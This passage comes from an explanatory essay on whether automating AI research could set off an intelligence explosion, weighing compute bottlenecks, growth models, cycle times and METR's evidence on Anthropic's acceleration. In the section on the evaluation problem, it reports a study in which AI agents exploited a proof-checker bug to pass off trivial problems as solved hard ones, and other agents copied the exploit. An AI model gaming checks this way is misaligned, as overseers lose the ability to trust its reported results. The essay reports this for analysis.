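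Copies could do much of the work of designing chips, but manufacturing a batch takes months and building a factory takes years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect faster feedback from software than from chips, because a company can put a better AI system to work almost as soon as it exists. Solomonoff's equations for a growing community of artificial researchers don't include the delay in producing chips. If new chips arrived several years after a better design, his figure of 11 years to infinity would be too short even if everything else in the model were right.

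### AI research needs the same chips

AI research looks more like software than medicine, since its experiments consist of training and testing models. But those experiments need a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models it released. A laboratory's AI copies run on the same kind of chips, so any chip running a copy is unavailable for experiments.

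A simple equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows the trade-off. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to model progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If the computing used for experiments stayed constant, a thousand times as much labour, counting both people and AI, would make progress about 45 times as fast. If copies do all the thinking and the laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, progress is fastest when 55% of the chips run copies and 45% run experiments. A laboratory that had used nearly all its chips for experiments would have to switch more than half of them to running copies.

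Long experiments add a delay that more chips may not remove. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In three months, a copy running at fifty times human speed would do twelve and a half years of thinking. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that more efficient methods shorten the training needed for a given ability. They say it is unclear how far either can go.

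Evidence from inside a company is recent and disputed. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

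Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research computing. Accounting for the growth in computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Greenblatt's equation implies that doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays constant, but only twice as much if computing also doubles. Anthropic's acceleration therefore may not show what AI labour can do on a fixed stock of chips. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

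### How far can more thinking replace computing?

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A taxi firm with twice as many drivers but no more cars gains little, so for taxis σ is close to 0. A farm might replace a machine with enough workers, so its σ is higher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the idea to AI research with a standard formula:

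research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research computing, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing. If σ is below 1 and computing stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The next table gives the ceilings when the two inputs have equal weight. They come from Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which expresses the elasticity σ in a different form.

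| σ | Fastest possible progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

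Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, which means thinking replaces computing easily. A second version gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking without more computing achieves nothing.

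The two versions give different results because they measure computing in different units. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The first version measures computing in operations, which became much cheaper relative to researchers. The companies bought so many more of them that computing's share of spending rose, which suggests that computing could easily replace researchers. The second version counts experiments nearly as large as the companies' biggest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not replace it.

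Which version is right depends on whether researchers need experiments close to full size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson says a crux is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas with little compute, and the first version is closer to the truth.

However, neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This holds constant the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They took the one-third figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much computing as training, a ratio 27 times as high,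 though it probably counts some training runs as experiments. Whitfill and Wu's baseline result also falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. That is below the threshold of 1, but it would still allow progress about 300 times as fast as today's if the inputs had equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Davidson wrote before these estimates appeared, but he anticipated the argument about full-size experiments. He says that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ near zero. It is weaker against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers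 also grew, which may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

He also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an AI workforce could grow by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI might find them within weeks. After asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, he considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would make computing a serious limit only late in an intelligence explosion.

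Some of his argument doesn't support the copies route, because copies can be faster and more numerous than the original but no smarter. He notes that studies of manufacturing account for more workers but not for smarter or faster ones, and that smarter researchers matter a great deal. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one rather than the median one.

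Even without a ceiling, limited computing power may slow research a lot. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. With that share, if σ is exactly 1, research effort grows only with the cube root of labour. Allowing for this cut the paper's estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below the level at which self-improvement would keep accelerating. Under the cube-root relationship, a millionfold increase in labour would make research 100 times as productive, compared with 2,000 times using Greenblatt's exponent and less than six times using the elasticity from manufacturing.

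A range from 6 to 2,000 is too wide for a confident forecast. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to narrow it, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They admit testing whether discoveries carry over to the largest models would need as much computing as a leading company's training run.

### Research that gets harder

A growing workforce may also face harder problems. The best-known evidence concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

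Genewein and colleagues reply that an artificial workforce could grow 18-fold very quickly. A company could start that many more copies within hours by taking chips from other work. If it didn't take those chips, and its effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could reach the same increase in about 15 months.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that hardware spending keeps rising. At constant spending, growth falls to about fourfold a year and the increase takes 25 months. Most of that growth comes from better algorithms, which are a product of AI research. If algorithms stopped improving, the same increase would take seven years through cheaper hardware alone. That is still far less than the four decades the chip industry took to expand its research.

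Research may get harder as a field advances rather than as years pass, and AI advances faster than chips did, so the effort it needs may also grow faster. Moore's law delivered about 22 doublings while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If AI algorithms followed the same pattern while becoming three times as efficient each year, the workforce would have to grow by about 23% a year to maintain that pace. Nobody knows whether AI algorithms follow this pattern, but a workforce that grows fourfold a year could keep up even if research got harder much faster than this.

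The reply is less convincing about equipment. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their 18-fold figure covers laboratories and machines as well as people. AI copies supply only the thinking, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. In AI research, the equipment is computing hardware, which grows about 3.75-fold a year at recent rates of spending and would take 26 months to grow 18-fold. Most other sciences cannot expand their equipment nearly that fast.

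### Which limits bind speed and which bind numbers

A laboratory can get round some of these limits by making its copies faster, and others by running more of them:

| Limit | Can faster copies overcome it? | Can more copies overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of reasoning needs the one before | Yes | No |
| Copies duplicate each other's work | Yes, one fast copy can replace several | No |
| Chips take time to exchange data | No | Yes |
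| An experiment takes a fixed time | No | No, though they can plan several at once |
| Equipment, patients or chips are scarce | Only by choosing experiments better | Only by choosing experiments better |
| Research gets harder | Yes, while speed keeps rising | Yes, while numbers keep rising |

Adding more AI copies does less to offset the increasing difficulty of research than making them faster. If the duplication exponent λ is 0.5, a workforce 18 times as large makes only 4.2 times as much progress.

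Fixed delays and scarce equipment limit both human and AI workers, and they affect how superintelligent a workforce of copies could be. Under DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, the human experts have ten years and the AI perhaps one. The experts could finish a six-year drug trial in ten years, but no number of copies could finish it in one. Unless the definition counts only the thinking, the copies could meet it in mathematics but not in medicine.

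## What does recursive self-improvement add?

A laboratory that only copies its model can run more copies by buying more chips, but every copy has the same abilities and needs the same amount of computing. With self-improvement, the copies' research leads to copies that are more capable or need less computing, which then do more research. How far this goes depends on how quickly research gets harder and how long each round of improvement takes.

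### Good's argument

Good's two stated premises are that an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people in every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Ord points out that Good also assumed the process could repeat, with each machine designing the next. But even endless repetition wouldn't guarantee an explosion. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement. In 2010, Chalmers stated the missing assumption explicitly, which is that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption might hold for some time and then fail.

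Good's machine also starts far above the human level. A single human-level copy is no better at designing AI than a human researcher, so his argument doesn't apply to it. But a million fast copies could do more design work than the laboratory's whole staff, so they could start recursive self-improvement even if none of them is smarter than a person.

Chips already run the software used to design better chips, but Chan and colleagues think the loop in AI may be different because AI can take over a growing share of the research. Each advance in software would then speed up a larger share of the work than the last.

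### Three kinds of loop

Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement into three kinds, by analogy with the ways human abilities have grown.

Genewein and colleagues' "genetic" loop improves designs, including model architectures, training methods and chips. A system's design determines how capable it could become with ideal data and computing, and how efficiently it uses the data and computing it actually gets. They think this loop could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for people since our species appeared, because AI systems could edit their own code quickly and in detail, while people can barely edit their own genes.

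The "memetic" loop works through data, as culture does for people. Any output that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes, contributes to it. Other copies can read these outputs in their contexts, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, or the developer can train the next model on them.

In the "cooperative" loop, specialisation frees resources, which the group uses to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook.

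Copies of a model can recursively improve how they work together without any change to the model itself. Suppose 1,000 copies each spend a fifth of their effort working out how the same large program behaves. They then assign 50 copies to specialize in the program, and the other 950 ask the specialists instead. Understanding the program now takes the work of 50 copies instead of 200, which frees the work of 150. If the group puts some of that freed effort into looking for further savings, it has begun to improve itself.

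This loop may not go far. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the agents are the same general model following different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Similarly, Ord expects some improvement from an agent that repeatedly redesigns its scaffold (the software around the model), but thinks it very unlikely that improvement will continue without limit unless the model itself changes.

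### The standard growth model

Most recent mathematical work on these loops adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. As before, λ is the duplication exponent. The depletion exponent, β, measures how quickly further ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

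growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays constant, this rate falls as technology advances. Jones suggested that past growth was steady because better technology had supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI can supply researchers much more directly. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing provides, and let C be the computing available to run them. Then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

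dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing fixed, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each advance adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows it down. If λ is greater than β, the first effect is larger, so the growth rate keeps rising and progress eventually overtakes any exponential. If λ equals β, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

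Suppose λ is 0.5 and efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. If β is 0.3, the exponent of A is 1.2 and efficiency after t years is (1 − 0.2t)^(−5). If β is 0.7, the exponent is 0.8 and efficiency is (1 + 0.2t)^5. The table compares these cases with ordinary exponential growth.

| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
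| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The cases give similar results in the first year, but in the third case the modeled quantity becomes infinite after five years. By then, the growth rate in the first case has halved. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinite value indicates that the model must stop describing reality before that date.

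### Is λ greater than β?

Ord's measurements of small groups of agents put λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. He had hoped for a lower figure, because a lower λ makes it harder to exceed β.

The history of chips can be used to estimate the ratio of the two exponents. For technology to grow at a constant rate, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Under Moore's law, chips went through about 22 doublings while research effort grew 18-fold, so β was about a fifth of λ. With that ratio, AI systems that designed the chips they ran on would be well above the threshold for accelerating growth. But the measured effort includes equipment as well as researchers, and each new generation of chips takes years.

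AI software has a much faster feedback loop, but Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to software research fell below the threshold once they accounted for the computing used in experiments. In the growth model, labour's exponent is smaller if research also depends on a fixed supply of computing. So whether λ exceeds β in software depends largely on how well thinking can replace experiments.

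Even a good measurement of returns might not settle the matter. Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between A and its rate of change, and returns could rise or fall after any period that researchers can observe. He still counts returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion. Measurements of AI progress are also rough, and near the threshold, small differences in returns completely change the long-run result.

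### An explosion of labour

Ord observes that this is really a model of a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because A measures efficiency. With an exponent of 1.2, a laboratory that starts with a million human-level copies could run about 3 billion on the same chips after four years, but each would be no more intelligent than the originals.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models AI systems that do research as well as people and become cheaper to run as AI progresses. This form of recursive self-improvement supplies the workforce needed to reach superintelligence through many copies. The copies still have to divide their tasks, avoid duplicating work and wait for experiments.

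Human history includes a slow loop of the same kind. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population over the past million years, which found that the economic growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people. In Kremer's model, larger populations produce more ideas and better technology supports larger populations, so growth accelerates without anyone becoming cleverer.

A laboratory could also use efficiency gains to make its copies faster, which would strengthen the loop. If a model shrinks to a quarter of its size without losing ability, each copy should run twice as fast under the square-root rule. The same chips produce four times as many tokens, so they can run twice as many copies at this higher speed. With λ at 0.5, doubling both the speed and the number of copies makes research 2.8 times as fast, while running four times as many copies at the old speed only makes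 it twice as fast. Using efficiency gains for speed would therefore raise the effective λ from 0.5 to 0.75, although delays between chips would limit how much faster the copies could run.

Ord regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient, and would presumably choose the best mix. But he doubts that efficiency alone would be enough for every kind of task. Today's training methods work best where software can score the answers, and even unlimited computing might not make a model good at other tasks. AI systems could therefore become much more efficient but still fall short of superintelligence because they remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

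There is no agreed scale for modeling intelligence itself, and the choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. It could become infinite if an AI completed every kind of task in the test with perfect reliability, even if that AI lacked creativity or learned much more slowly than a person.

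### How long each cycle takes

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. A laboratory has to find a better method, use it to build a system, and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time".

If the generation time has a minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current value. Over five cycles, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It stays finite after any finite number of cycles, whereas in the continuous version of the same equation it becomes infinite after one unit of time.

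A three-month generation time greatly reduces growth in the case with exponent 1.2. If each cycle adds a quarter of the annual growth rate at its start, efficiency after four years is about 200 times its original level, instead of 3,125 times. After five years it is about 2,400 times, instead of infinite. Exponential growth would give only 148 times, so the loop is still fast with a minimum cycle length.

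Growth becomes vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive cycles take one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take one year, half a year, a third and so on, their total length has no limit, so only finitely many fit into any finite period. Ord proves that growth becomes vertical exactly when the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains can even shrink from one cycle to the next, as long as their total has no limit.

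Running copies faster shortens only part of the time needed to produce a new generation of AI. Suppose each generation takes six months of thinking and three months of training. Copies running at fifty times human speed would cut the thinking to under four days, but the cycle would still take more than three months. More or faster copies would then make little difference, and the laboratory would need research that shortens training. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI systems that make each new generation faster to train and run, but they do not suggest that such gains could continue indefinitely.

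Self-improvement loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. According to Ord, improving a scaffold may take seconds, better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

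The sequence Ord considers most plausible starts with exponential progress at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time stops falling, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It levels off as improvements run out. The hardware, the algorithms or the available training data could set the limit, which may be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

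### The evaluation problem

Recursive self-improvement depends on being able to tell which changes make a system better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They know of no method that can test general intelligence above the human level and also keep up with rapidly improving systems. Without such tests, self-improvement might stall, or systems might score higher without becoming more capable.

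In one study, AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers thought such agents could have contained it if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in a person.

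A laboratory could ask AI to write harder tests, or it could judge its systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Automated tests can be quick, but somebody still has to make sure that they measure general ability and that the systems remain safe. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but results arrive slowly and irregularly, so relying on it would lengthen the generation time.

Formal proof avoids some of these difficulties. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. But it needs a complete description of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. No laboratory can prove in this way that a new training method will produce an AI that is better at science.

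The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come largely from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Getting better at those tasks does not show that a model can choose worthwhile research. He also thinks a self-improvement loop needs varied inputs, which many copies of one trained model may not supply.

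He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run studies and interpret the results, and the human authors graded the work. The agents could handle much of the engineering, but they did not use feedback well or abandon approaches that had clearly failed. This experiment is better evidence about research judgement than a coding benchmark, but it tested only agents available in mid-2026, and a self-improvement loop could start with later ones.

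### Automated research at Anthropic

*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) describes how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic.

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

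Self-reported gains vary widely. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Speed may increase more than value if AI mostly speeds up less important tasks.

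Anthropic's tests of each new Claude model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model, give a clearer picture of progress. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

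In a harder test, Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic compared the weak model's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of the gap the agents closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to improve those models.

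Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments selected because one of its researchers had made a poor choice. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. For Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the figure was 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding human mistakes, but the test doesn't show that their judgement is better overall.

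Anthropic argues that better judgement may not be essential. Major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could accelerate research substantially while people still chose its direction. Salvaggio's objection is stronger against full automation, because no person would notice that a line of research had failed.

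### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR examined whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

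The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', so benchmarks understate their progress.

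Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half. The public evidence for METR's figure is thin. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers.

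Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubled pace implies a much larger gain for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress in capabilities comes from better algorithms and more training computing. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
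2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. After several months, she estimates that it must have reached about ten times.

Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Both figures are rough, and she thinks the true gain could be substantially higher or lower, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

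Cotra compares the gain to having a researcher experience ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, however many, because they would get in one another's way. If she is right, AI has so far helped Anthropic's researchers more like extra speed would than like extra colleagues would.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly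 passed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### A one-time speed-up or a compounding loop?

AI can make research much faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. Ord imagines AI development following the same path as before, but ten times as fast. Each year would bring a decade's progress, which could be very dangerous, but the gains would not compound any more than they had under human researchers.

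In Jones's model, even a permanent gain in productivity raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI makes all researchers ten times as productive but never gets better at helping them, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. If λ and β are both 0.5, progress at first becomes about three times as fast. But the laboratory also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually returns to its old level. The laboratory's algorithms eventually become ten times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is a lead of about two years at the usual threefold gain a year.

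In a compounding loop, gains would keep increasing because each generation of AI helped more than the last. Results on Anthropic's code-speed test follow this pattern, but the task is narrow. The overall pace of AI progress is harder to interpret because other things can raise it too. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new way of training could produce that pattern even if people had done all the research.

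Revenue growth can also resemble self-improvement. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined rate rises even if neither company speeds up. Revenue also pays for more computing, which improves the models and brings in more revenue, a feedback loop that doesn't require AI to do any research.

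A laboratory could separate these causes by giving successive models the same research problems and the same amount of computing, then measuring how much each improves the next model. If the improvements grew from one generation to the next, buying more computing could not explain the growth. The problems would have to involve training full-size models, since gains on small ones may not carry over.

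Changes in generation time would provide further evidence. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long their initial training and reinforcement learning cycles take. If cycles kept getting shorter as AI did more of the work, progress could keep accelerating even if each cycle brought the same gain. If cycles stopped getting shorter at three months, growth could still be very fast, but further acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each cycle.

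METR's figures cover only about a year of faster progress, so they can't yet show whether AI's help with research is staying at its present level or compounding. If it is staying level, the pace should begin to fall back unless other inputs grow faster. If it is compounding, the next generation of models should speed up research by more than the current one, even with the same staff and chips.

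## Does superintelligence require recursive self-improvement?

AI probably doesn't need recursive self-improvement to achieve superhuman results in fields where most of the work is thinking. A mind better than any human one would require a better design, but people could in principle supply it. Once a laboratory had many fast copies of human-level AI, recursive self-improvement would almost certainly start anyway, and in a broad sense it already has.

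### Superhuman results from human-level minds

Genewein and colleagues imagine that individual AI systems stop improving near human level while effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. After a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. The copies could split up hard problems as companies and markets do. If size alone can make such groups superhuman, more compute would be enough for superintelligence, even though no single copy would be a genius. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether size alone can do this, and whether the groups would be superhuman at most research or only at a narrow set of tasks.

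The tenfold rate includes a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which someone has to discover. If the copies discover them, the thought experiment already contains a loop that improves efficiency. Without better algorithms, hardware growth at recent rates would multiply the number of copies about 550,000-fold in ten years, or only about 58-fold if spending also stopped growing. With a duplication exponent (λ) of 0.5, the 550,000-fold increase makes research about 740 times as fast, and the 58-fold increase makes it about eight times as fast.

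The laboratory may not need ten years of growth, because DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is relative to people, and adding more people also brings diminishing returns. If λ is 0.7 for the fifty thousand human experts, together they progress about 1,950 times as fast as one of them alone. For a million copies at fifty times human speed to progress ten times as fast as the experts, their λ must be at least 0.43. Ord's estimates for small groups of agents run from 0.48 to 0.70, so the copies would reach that rate if those estimates held for a million. At the six to nine times human speed of today's models, the copies would need a λ of 0.56 to 0.59, around the middle of Ord's range.

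This calculation assumes that each copy is as good as one of the experts and that nobody has to wait for experiments. It also assumes that human-level minds can solve any problem with enough work. People who doubt that faster and more numerous copies would lead to superintelligence dispute this last assumption.

### Two pictures without a self-improving agent

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of fast copies in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumes that engineers can scan and run brains long before anyone understands them well enough to redesign them, so ems stay roughly as clever as the people they came from. In his scenario, employers copy the most productive workers, and most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human. Many are made for a single task, then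 end or retire to a slower speed.

Hanson estimates that this economy might double about every month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The em society could outproduce ours in almost everything without any em being a genius. Its growth does involve a feedback loop, since ems build the computers that run more ems, as in Solomonoff's equations. But the feedback comes mainly from production, and the minds themselves hardly change.

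In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes superintelligence as a growing collection of AI services rather than a single agent. Each service has a limited job, such as translating, designing circuits or testing software, and some develop new services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, although no single system would have long-term goals of its own or rewrite itself.

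Drexler's account still includes recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, because AI helps to develop better AI. The process is spread across an industry, where people can decide at many points what to build next. Hanson's ems are therefore the better example of superhuman output without recursive self-improvement, since Drexler's services show only that the process doesn't need a self-improving agent.

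Both pictures are forecasts of how an economy might work, and neither is based on a real example. Hanson's also depends on brain emulation, which is far from ready. But his emulations would have the advantage of starting with more variety than copies of a language model, because they would come from hundreds of different people.

### Better minds designed by people

People don't need human-level AI to build systems that outperform them in some field. DeepMind's researchers did this with AlphaZero in chess and AlphaFold in protein folding. People might build a general system better than any person in the same way, if they kept enlarging models or found a new way to train them.

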